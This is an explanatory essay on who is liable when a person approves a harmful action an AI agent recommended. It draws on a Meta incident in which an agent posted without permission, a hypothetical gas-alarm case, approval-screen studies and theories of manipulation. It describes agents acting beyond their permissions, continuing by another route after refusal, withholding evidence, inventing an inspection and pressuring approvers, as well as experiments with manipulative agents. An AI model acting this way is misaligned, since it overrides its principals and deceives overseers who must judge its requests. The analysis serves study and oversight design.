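# Who is responsible when a person approves a harmful action that an AI agent recommended

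## How a recommendation becomes an approved harm

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps, uses software tools and recommends or takes actions. Organisations that use agents often allow a proposed action to go ahead only after an authorised person, the approver, has approved it. The approval is the recorded act that authorises the action. This arrangement is meant to keep people in control, but it also makes the approver the easiest person to identify when the action harms somebody. Others also played a part in the harm. The deployer is the organisation that put the agent to use and gave it its access and permissions, and the developer built the model or the agent product. Sometimes another person also misused the agent for their own purposes. Courts, auditors and incident investigators all have to attribute the harm among these parties, but they do so for different purposes.

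A fairly mild case occurred at Meta in March 2026. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported from internal messages and an incident report. The answer was wrong. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the colleague followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees could reach company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said that nobody had misused user data and, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

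The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) carries the company's fuller reply. Spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the exposure would not have happened had the person who acted on the answer "known better, or did other checks". Clayton added that a disclaimer in the footer marked the post as automated, and that the employee's own reply on the thread showed they knew this. Meta's reply assumes that giving advice is not acting, and that someone who knowingly follows advice is responsible for the consequences. A lawyer would recognise this as an intervening-act argument, which holds that a later person's act ends the legal responsibility of whoever came earlier. Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, read the reply as shifting the blame to human error. The AI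 Incident Database's *Meta Internal AI Agent Reportedly Gave Advice That Allegedly Exposed Sensitive Data* (2026) lists Meta as the alleged developer and deployer and does not name an engineer.

Clayton is right that a check would have prevented the exposure, but the exposure also would not have happened if the agent had not posted without permission. Posting was an action, whatever one calls the content of the post. The Verge also observes that a human adviser might have tested the advice before sharing it. The incident involved no formal approval, since nobody asked the colleague to authorise anything. The only approval at issue was the engineer's permission to post, which the agent never obtained.

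### From evidence to harm

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a block of flats with the help of an AI agent, which reads the building's sensors and maintenance records and can switch equipment off once the facilities manager agrees. The agent recommends switching off a gas alarm as faulty, and the manager approves. The alarm was working. Gas later poisons three tenants, and their damages come to £300,000.

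No single party controls all six steps that lead from the sensor data to the injured tenants: evidence, recommendation, approval screen, approval, execution, and harm.

The agent starts by gathering evidence, such as the alarm's signal history or an old inspection report. The deployer controls what the agent can reach, because it connects the systems and grants access. The contractors who wrote the records control whether they are accurate. The way the developer built and trained the agent strongly influences what it searches for and what it keeps. The agent, not a person, then writes a recommendation based on this evidence. The developer's training and the deployer's standing instructions (to cut down on false alarms, say) shape that recommendation. Anyone else who can slip instructions to the agent also gains some control over it.

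The manager reviews the recommendation on an approval screen, which is probably the step that people most easily overlook. The developer often supplies the screen's layout, and the deployer can often change it. But the agent may write much of the text, and so make the case for approving its own recommendation.

The manager controls the approval, but the deployer decides how many requests arrive in a day and how much time and training the manager has for them. Execution depends on permissions. The company could have withheld the power to disable safety equipment or required a second signature, but it did neither, so one click silenced the alarm. At Meta, by contrast, the colleague made the change personally. The last step is harm, which requires gas as well as a silent alarm, so whoever maintains the boiler controls part of it, and a second alarm could still have interrupted the sequence.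 Harm also depends on how long the problem lasts. Meta's exposure ended within two hours, but a disabled alarm gives no sign that anything is wrong, so it could go unnoticed for longer.

"The developer" may be several companies. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists the stages an AI system can go through: collecting data, training a model, building software around it, adjusting it for a particular task, testing, release and monitoring. A different firm may handle each stage, possibly in a different country. In the paper's example of a medical diagnosis system, the healthcare provider has immediate control because it could stop using the tool, but it may have had little say in the design. The firm that prepared the training data may have influenced the outcome a good deal, even though it never meets the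 patient.

### Causing harm and answering for it

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of causation. One is but-for causation, where the harm would not have happened without the cause. Clayton's remark about checks has this form, but it is weak as an account of responsibility because nearly everyone involved meets the test. The alarm would have stayed on without the manager's click. It would also have stayed on without the agent's recommendation, without the company's decision to give an agent power over alarms, and perhaps without some choice the developer made in training.

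A legal cause is a but-for cause that the law treats as close enough to the harm to carry liability. In the English law of negligence, this depends largely on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that has passed every applicable test and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The companies behind the robot might argue that they could not have foreseen the injury. That argument is harder to win than it looks, because even a very small risk can count as foreseeable and the defendant need not have foreseen the exact mechanism. It is enough that a robot moving around the same rooms as an infant might hurt the infant somehow. The companies may still escape liability if they took all reasonable precautions, because they would then have breached no duty. The developer of the building's agent is in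 much the same position. It is easy to foresee that an agent with control over gas alarms might silence a working one, so the dispute would be about what the developer did to address that risk.

Proving that a fault in the agent caused the harm is another obstacle, because the tenants may have to show why the agent made its recommendation. That is likely to require expensive experts, and the developer may resist disclosing technical details by calling them trade secrets. English courts have some flexibility in deciding causation. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Tom Whittaker, a lawyer who sat on the expert group for a 2026 legal statement on AI harms, notes that judges may ask whether a party materially contributed to the damage when they cannot call it the but-for cause. Whittaker also remarks that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts.

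In a civil claim, the tenants seek compensation and must prove their case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. In a criminal case, the state seeks a conviction and punishment, and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Most civil claims over accidents allege negligence, which requires no bad intention. In Whittaker's summary, a person is liable if they owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and thereby caused foreseeable harm. Most crimes also require a guilty mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. A person is reckless if they knowingly and unreasonably take a risk. Causing death by careless driving is an exception, because it is a crime that doesn't require a guilty mind.

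A company can generally be guilty only through a person whose acts and state of mind the law attributes to it. The Law Commission describes a hypothetical company whose AI system writes to investors and makes false statements because it has learned that they sell. No employee reads the messages before they go out. Knowingly or recklessly making false statements to induce investment is an offence, but the prosecutor has to show what people at the company knew or what risk they consciously ran. What the system "learned" does not count. If nobody knew and nobody was reckless, there is no crime, even though a salesman who knowingly sent the same messages would have committed one.

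A party can therefore cause harm without being blameworthy. If the manager checked everything a careful person would have checked, the manager did nothing wrong, even though the approval silenced the alarm. A party can also owe compensation without being blameworthy. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even when the employer itself was careful. Makers of defective products owe damages without proof of carelessness, although Whittaker notes that English law currently applies this rule to tangible goods and is unlikely to count pure software among them.

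Having to explain what happened is a separate burden. The developer may hold the only technical evidence of why the agent called the alarm faulty, and an investigator will want that evidence whether or not the developer has to pay anything. The manager can at least describe what they looked at and why they agreed. The Law Commission warns that a model's own account of how it reached an output is not necessarily reliable. Clayton replies that because a check would have prevented the exposure, the person who did not check is the one to look at. That step from cause towards blame may be right, but it needs a further argument about what that person could reasonably have been expected to do.

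### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

An AI system is not currently a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. Legal personality is a set of rights and obligations that usually includes being able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand have it, which suggests that it depends more on legal choice than on a thing's internal nature. Because AI systems lack it, the Law Commission concludes that liability has to fall on a person or an organisation. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the 2026 statement on which Whittaker advised, starts from the same premise. The statement does not bind any court, but several leading technology barristers helped draft it.

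Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another person's wrong. Whittaker notes that because the agent is not a person, nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. The company is therefore liable if the facilities manager was careless, but not vicariously liable if the manager was careful and the agent got it wrong. In that case, the tenants would need to show that the company or the developer was itself at fault, or that the company had a duty it could not delegate.

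Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho was the first, in 2022, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids governmental entities to recognise legal personhood in AI, as well as in weather and astronomical objects. Tennessee's bill became law in April 2026, according to LegiPlex's *Tennessee House Bill HB0849* (2025). Part of the motive is liability. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) accepts that concern but objects to the permanence of these laws, none of which sets a date for reconsideration.

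Some writers propose giving certain AI systems a form of legal personality, partly to close "liability gaps", cases in which a system does harm and no person is liable. The Law Commission sees a risk that developers would use such systems to avoid liability themselves, and notes the difficulty of giving a system assets worth suing for. It also points out that people injure one another every day without anyone being liable, so a gap is a defect only where the purposes of civil or criminal law require someone to be liable.

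### Six versions of the gas alarm

The invented case has six versions, which differ only in how the approval comes about. In each, the same manager approves the same action, the same three tenants fall ill, and the damages are £300,000.

| Version | What lay behind the request | What the manager had on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent made a reasonable error. | A fair account of evidence that pointed to a fault |
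| B | The agent had retrieved a report saying the alarm was sound, and left it out. | The case for a fault, with no sign of the report |
| C | The agent falsely stated that an engineer had inspected the alarm. | The false statement |
| D | The agent repeated the request, with mounting warnings about delay. | The same request again, more urgent each time |
| E | The agent supplied the report saying the alarm was sound. | The report, which the manager did not open |
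| F | A person had secretly set up the agent to obtain the approval. | Nothing that pointed to that person |

A bare record of the approval would look the same in every row, showing a name, a time and an alarm switched off. B and E involve the same report, which the manager had no chance to read in B and did not read in E despite having the chance. B also raises a question of but-for causation, because if the manager would have approved even with the report in full view, leaving it out made no difference to the tenants. In C the screen shows a false statement that would make a human author look like a liar, but there may be no human author. In F a person is behind the request and may have the guilty mind that a prosecutor needs to prove. F also falls largely outside the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, which deals with people who did not set out to cause harm.

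## How much an approver can really check

A record of an approval shows that somebody agreed to an action. It doesn't show whether that person was in a position to judge it. For an approval to be a real decision, four conditions have to hold:

1. The approver has the relevant information, including any facts that would lead a careful person to refuse.
2. The approver can understand it. A facilities manager can probably follow an inspection report but may make nothing of a table of raw sensor readings.
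3. The approver has enough time to consider it, given everything else waiting for a decision that day.
4. The approver can refuse without penalty. This power is weak if a refusal earns a reprimand for slowing things down, or if the same request simply comes back.

If one of these four conditions is missing, the approval is more like a signature on a delivery note, which shows that somebody took the parcel but not whether they looked inside. The conditions concern what the approver was able to do, so someone who had the facts, the knowledge, the time and a free choice but clicked without reading still gave a real approval, though a careless one. The conditions are also matters of degree, because a request to dim the corridor lights needs far less scrutiny than one to silence a gas alarm.

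### What the screen changes

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the approval screen affects what people approve. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to review requests from an agent that handled email, cloud documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were unsafe, meaning they would break a restriction the user had set at the start. In one scenario, the user allows an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier, and the request does not show this.

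The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. A second screen added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the log but organised them by consequence. It quoted the restriction at the top and, just above the buttons, stated what the action would do given the earlier steps, with links to the evidence. In the invoice case, the reviewer could read there that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the action with the restriction.

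| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

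Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of organising those facts is less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their model, runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Organising the facts may therefore have made no difference to unsafe approvals, although people seemed to decide about five seconds faster. Where a violation depended on links across several steps, the consequence screen did no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

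People approved seven fewer of the 120 legitimate requests with the consequence screen than with the conventional prompt. That small loss would matter more in a real office, where unsafe requests are presumably rare. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 requests are unsafe and that people behave as they did in the study. Switching to the consequence screen would then stop about three more unsafe actions and block about 58 more legitimate ones, which is worthwhile for gas alarms but not for calendar invitations. Reviewing would also take longer. At the median pace, 100 requests would take about 55 minutes with the consequence screen, compared with 27 with the conventional prompt, so a company that improves the information without allowing more time leaves its approvers more rushed.

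The participants were volunteers judging invented cases, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. People who see an unsafe request once a month may well do worse than people for whom every second request is unsafe.

### Fatigue, trust and deception

Even a clear description of an action doesn't guarantee that the approver will scrutinise it much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds per decision. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone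 the airport to confirm a flight, which is hard to call a mistake because plenty of travellers would welcome it. But 12 let it read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Another 35 participants first wrote standing rules for whether the agent should go ahead, ask or never act in each of four areas, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved 66.8% of the extra actions. The reason they were more lenient is unclear, and the comparison is imperfect because Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control, so an approver's sense of control is weak evidence that they had it.

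A busy approver may have only eight seconds to check an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents working on users' files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the approval was automatic. Some users had switched on a "YOLO mode" that allows every action, because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run.

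*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. An auditor might mistake them for growing confidence in the agent. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still within the limit. People with that experience may reasonably conclude that refusing achieves little.

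Approvers may also trust the system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output and to discount other evidence. The Law Commission distinguishes it from automation complacency, in which an operator comes to assume the system is infallible and stops watching it closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Refusing a request often takes extra effort too, because someone then has to find another way to deal with the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, finds mixed earlier evidence on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse and suggests that the effect depends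 on the task.

Much of this research may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, and three of the studies that did find bias found much less of it under the same conditions. Five others recruited online workers, who benefited from finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. These findings are encouraging for the facilities manager, who knows the building and has good reason to care whether its alarms work.

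Approvers do worse when the agent is deceiving them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic jobs, such as choosing the best candidate for a post, with an agent that misled them. Afterwards they asked neutrally whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. Among those who had seen only an ordinary disclaimer, 8.6% reported noticing something. Stronger warnings raised this to 20% and 25%. Participants with advanced IT expertise did slightly worse than the rest under every type of warning, though the gaps are small enough to be chance. Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants had said they often check AI output. One said of their checking, "I only checked the first few things if they matched".

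Li and colleagues measured what people reported noticing, which may differ from what they would have refused. Their participants were also online workers doing invented jobs, so the survey's criticism applies here too. Even so, skill and diligence offer limited protection against a deceptive agent. An approver who sees only what the agent shows needs an independent source to check it against.

### Who absorbs the blame

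In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish studied several high-profile accidents in automated systems and their media coverage. Her term "moral crumple zone" describes how people can wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the moral version, according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system. This can happen without anyone intending it.

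Approval screens make it easy for a company to shift blame to the approver. The company can let an agent generate requests at machine speed, have a manager click to approve each one, and point to the click when somebody gets hurt. The click costs almost nothing and puts the manager's name in the record, whether or not the manager could judge the request. The company then has little reason to pay for a better screen or a second reviewer, because the cheap version shifts the blame just as well. Meta's reply after its March incident also leaned toward shifting blame this way. The studies of approvers strengthen the case against companies, because a deployer that knows of them can foresee that its approvers will let through a fair share of harmful requests.

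Professionals accept a duty to check, and this is often a large part of what clients pay them for. The Law Commission discusses lawyers who have given courts AI-written arguments citing cases that do not exist. It considers lawyers responsible for their own statements, whatever tool they used. Such over-reliance would almost certainly breach their professional rules, could amount to negligence, and might put them in contempt of court. They are not excused because the citations looked convincing. If the law excused approvers whenever a machine had persuaded them, they would have less reason to check, and the people whom the checks protect would be worse off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with.

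The lawyers' case is easy because all four conditions hold. The citation is on the page, a lawyer knows how to look it up, checking takes a few minutes, and nobody punishes a lawyer for deleting a fake case. Blame does less good where the conditions fail, since punishing people for missing a fact they could not see won't help them see it next time. But it might make them refuse to approve anything they cannot judge, or demand a better screen. That is probably the best reason to hold approvers responsible even when their working conditions are poor, but it applies only if they can refuse without penalty.

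The law can make refusal risky. In another of the Law Commission's examples, an AI system diagnoses a tumour and recommends chemotherapy, but the doctor has doubts. There is evidence that AI does better than people on some diagnostic tests, so a doctor who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong might be in breach of duty. The Commission leaves open when a professional should depart from such advice, and its paper proposes no reforms.

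The Commission also points out that users may reasonably be unaware of a system's limits, and suggests that the developer or distributor should perhaps have a duty to inform them. Public authorities face a further difficulty because officials have to use their discretion case by case, and an official who habitually follows the system's output has in effect given up that discretion.

A court can find both the manager and the company at fault and divide the damages between them, so a careless manager may still be liable even if the company's oversight arrangements were poor.

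### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned some of these concerns into legal duties. Under the AI Act's main rule on oversight, shown as amended on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the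 Commission's *Article 26* page.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The Annex III rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them only days before (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, one reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies could follow to comply. By October they had published one standard, on quality management.

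Of the four conditions, Article 14 covers understanding fairly well. It also gives overseers the means to override the system, but it doesn't protect them from a manager who dislikes delays. Time gets the least attention, since neither article sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of requests per person, although one could argue that "necessary support" includes enough staff.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act handles over-reliance. It requires developers only to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, and awareness may not change much. Participants in Li and colleagues' study rated a medical task as the most dangerous of nine, yet noticed only 7.3% of the deceptions in it. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty falls on developers, although the bias arises among the deployer's staff and partly from how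 the deployer organises their work. Enforcement would also be difficult, because proving that somebody relied too much on a system usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

The Act would probably not have helped the three poisoned tenants, because it would not normally apply to a block of flats in England. Even in an EU country, the agent might not count as high-risk, because Annex III covers only certain uses in sectors such as critical infrastructure, according to Lewis Silkin.

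### A missing report and an unread one

In version B of the gas alarm case, the agent had retrieved a report saying that the alarm was working properly, but left it out. Even an expert with plenty of time to review the recommendation would have lacked that information. The manager could have phoned the inspection contractor, but nothing on the screen gave a reason to, and the company had brought in the agent partly so that the manager would not have to search the records. A very careful person might still insist on an inspection before silencing any gas alarm. If the manager deserves criticism, it is for accepting too little evidence for a dangerous step, not for missing a report they never had.

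In version E, the agent supplied the report and the manager did not open it. If the report was clearly labelled and written in plain language, and the manager had ten minutes to spare and was free to refuse, then the approval was real and the manager was careless. But if the report was the fourteenth of twenty attachments, its file name was a string of digits, and this was the sixtieth request of the morning, then the manager had access to it only in the way that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had access to the full log. Those volunteers approved about a third of the unsafe requests. An investigator who knows only that the agent supplied the report cannot tell these situations apart. It would help to know where the report appeared, how many other requests were waiting, and what had happened to people who refused earlier ones.

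Whether a case is version B or version E can also depend on how the screen was designed. Hossain and colleagues designed their consequence screen to draw on a separate record of the agent's steps, because the agent's own account might be wrong. A similar screen could have turned version B into version E by listing the inspection report among the documents the agent had opened, even though the agent left it out of its recommendation. The developer or the company could have built such a screen, but the manager could not.

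## What counts as manipulation by an AI agent

Every recommendation influences the approver toward a decision, and the deployer usually wants it to. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, withholding information, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness instead of giving good reasons. Philosophers disagree about what these methods have in common, and about whether a machine without intentions can manipulate anyone.

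### Error, persuasion and manipulation

In version A of the gas alarm case, the agent makes an honest error but describes its evidence fairly, so it is using rational persuasion, which means offering someone reasons and evidence they can examine for themselves. Rational persuasion can lead to a bad decision without being manipulative.

Version C is deception by false statement, because no engineer had inspected the alarm. Version B is deception by omission, which is harder to define because every summary leaves something out. An omission deceives when what remains gives a false impression about something that matters to the decision. True statements can deceive in the same way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells you about real, recent crashes to keep you off a plane. The building's agent could likewise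 list three false alarms that happened in other blocks and let the manager conclude that this one is false too.

In Version D, the agent pressures the manager by making refusal tiresome or frightening, possibly without stating anything false. None of the six versions involves exploiting a known weakness, but an agent could do that too. Suppose the approval history shows that the manager accepts almost everything after half past four on a Friday, and the agent holds its doubtful requests until then. Everything on the screen could be true and complete, but the agent would still be using the timing to take advantage of the manager.

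### What the methods have in common

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Deception is one way to exert such influence. Persuasion and coercion don't count as manipulation because both are open.

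This account fits versions B and C if the agent can have the necessary intention, because the missing report and the invented inspection are hidden from the manager. Version D is a problem for it, because the manager sees every request and knows what the agent is asking for. Susser and colleagues reply that people who seem to manipulate openly are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. That may be true of a guilt trip, but it doesn't fit well when the agent makes the same request five times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, makes the same point with the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone. The parent knows what the teenager wants, and most people would still call the nagging manipulative.

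*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) also raises a moral objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. On that view, the obvious remedy is to train people to spot manipulation, which shifts the burden from the manipulator to the victim. A company could use this reasoning to blame its facilities manager for failing to spot it.

In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, for example, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. By this account, the agent manipulates the manager in version C by creating a false belief, and in version B by fixing the manager's attention on the evidence of a fault. Version D is manipulation if the agent exaggerated the consequences of delay, because it then induced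 a fear that the situation did not justify. If the warnings were accurate, the manager's worry was appropriate and the repeated requests were not manipulation.

Noggle's newer "Mistake Account", from 2025, tries to cover pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it treats pressure as manipulative when it gets someone to act against their own better judgement. A manager makes that mistake if they approve to stop the messages while still thinking somebody should inspect the alarm, but not if they have come to think that approving is sensible. The log of requests could be identical in both cases.

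Supporters of these views also disagree about whether the influencer must regard the induced belief or emotion as faulty, or it only has to be faulty in fact. In Version A, the manager ends up with a false belief about the alarm. A purely factual standard with no requirement of intent would therefore count Version A, like every other honest mistake, as manipulation.

A third approach treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the intimidated patient agrees to take it. This approach describes version D well but does not cover B or C, and most of its supporters claim only that some manipulation is pressure. In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined the categories in his starting definition of manipulation as influence "by means of deception or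 pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness". That definition covers versions B, C and D as well as the Friday afternoon requests.

Critics usually object that definitions that list manipulative methods don't explain why the items belong together. Klenk adds that each item has its own false positives and needs its own remedy. These are fair criticisms of a philosophical theory, but they matter less to an investigator, who has to find out which method the agent used regardless. A finding that the agent left out a contrary report is more useful than a finding that it manipulated the manager.

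Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is influence that is indifferent to reasons. It aims to be effective, but its method is not chosen in order to show the person reasons. For example, some website software tests several page designs and automatically adopts the one that sells the most, which may be a misleading design that nobody at the company chose or wanted. On this view, whether the agent in version D manipulated the manager depends on why it kept asking. If new readings had made a fault more likely, repeating the request gave the manager a reason. If the agent repeated itself because repeated requests tend to succeed, it was manipulating the manager, even if each message was accurate.

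### Manipulating without intending to

One argument for requiring intent is that harmful influence can be accidental. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that is trying out actions during training and happens to influence someone in a covert and harmful way. Its training would reward the behaviour, but the system does not engage in it consistently, so calling this manipulation seems too strong. However, many people doubt that AI systems have intentions at all. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) questions whether an assistant can literally intend a user to believe something false, although it accepts that an assistant may make misleading statements when they serve its objective. If manipulation requires intent and agents have none, only a person could have manipulated the facilities manager, and in versions B, C and D there may be no such person.

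One reply is that this demands more of machines than of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them without consciously meaning to. Marcia Baron argues that wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it is enough for manipulation. But Joan has a mind that could hold an unacknowledged motive, so her example does not settle the matter for software.

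A second reply is that intent can be inferred from stable, goal-directed behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether the system has a mind. They also describe a stricter definition by co-author Henry Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result.

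Besides intent, Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by incentives, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increased its reward in training. A developer who trained the building's agent on how often people approve its requests would have created such an incentive, but the agent may not have learned to act on it. Covertness is the extent to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them. It is difficult to measure by asking people whether they were aware, because they can be wrong and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and people disagree about which changes in someone's beliefs are harmful. Approval complicates this further, because the agent influenced the manager but the tenants were injured.

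Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition of manipulation. If the definition requires intent, applying it means measuring intent, and there is no agreed way to do that. A definition without intent would also count accidental influence as manipulation.

The formal work on deception offers a more precise test. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception by three conditions:

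1. The system intentionally causes the other party's decision.
2. The other party has a false belief about some proposition.
3. The system does not itself believe that proposition.

The definition bases both belief and intention on behaviour. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would be content to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Investigators could adapt this idea to version C by running the agent many times in a copy of the building's systems, with approval automatic in half the runs and in doubt in the other half. If the agent mentions the imaginary inspection mainly when approval is in doubt, the sentence is probably there for its effect on the manager. If the agent mentions it equally often in both halves, it is more likely to be inventing a routine detail of the kind that maintenance records usually contain. The incident itself provides only one run, which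 isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A third reply is to set intent aside and look at the effect on the person. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. The word "systematically" helps exclude honest errors like the one in version A, but it also means that one approval cannot establish deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts that such broad definitions are useful for classifying risks, but argues that they are too coarse to explain a model's behaviour. A model may produce the same false sentence because its training made those words likely or because the sentence will mislead somebody.

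When judging the manager's approval, the effect of the agent's behavior on the manager matters more than its cause. A false inspection report damages the manager's decision equally whether the agent invented it by accident or produced it to win approval. The cause matters more when judging whoever built the agent, because random invention and a learned habit of deceiving approvers are different defects that need different fixes.

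Intent can also come from outside the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking at what the designers wanted, what the product is for, what the user wanted, or what effects were foreseeable. The foreseeability test resembles negligence and does not require intent. It is probably the most practical test for the building's agent, whose developer may have only wanted to make a helpful product. Carroll and colleagues stress that attributing intent to a system does not absolve its designers.

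### Experiments on steering people's choices

Researchers have shown that AI systems can steer people toward bad choices when given that goal. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 participants and agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants made hypothetical decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an agent for at least ten turns and rated them again.

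The first agent had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden objective that earned it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. The third had the same objective and a list of established psychological tactics. In the emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful agent, 42.3% with the second agent, and 41.5% with the third. In the financial decisions, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative agent. The paper gives two figures for the helpful agent in those decisions, 28.3% in the results and 35.8% in the abstract, so the gap between the helpful and manipulative agents was between 24 and 33 percentage points.

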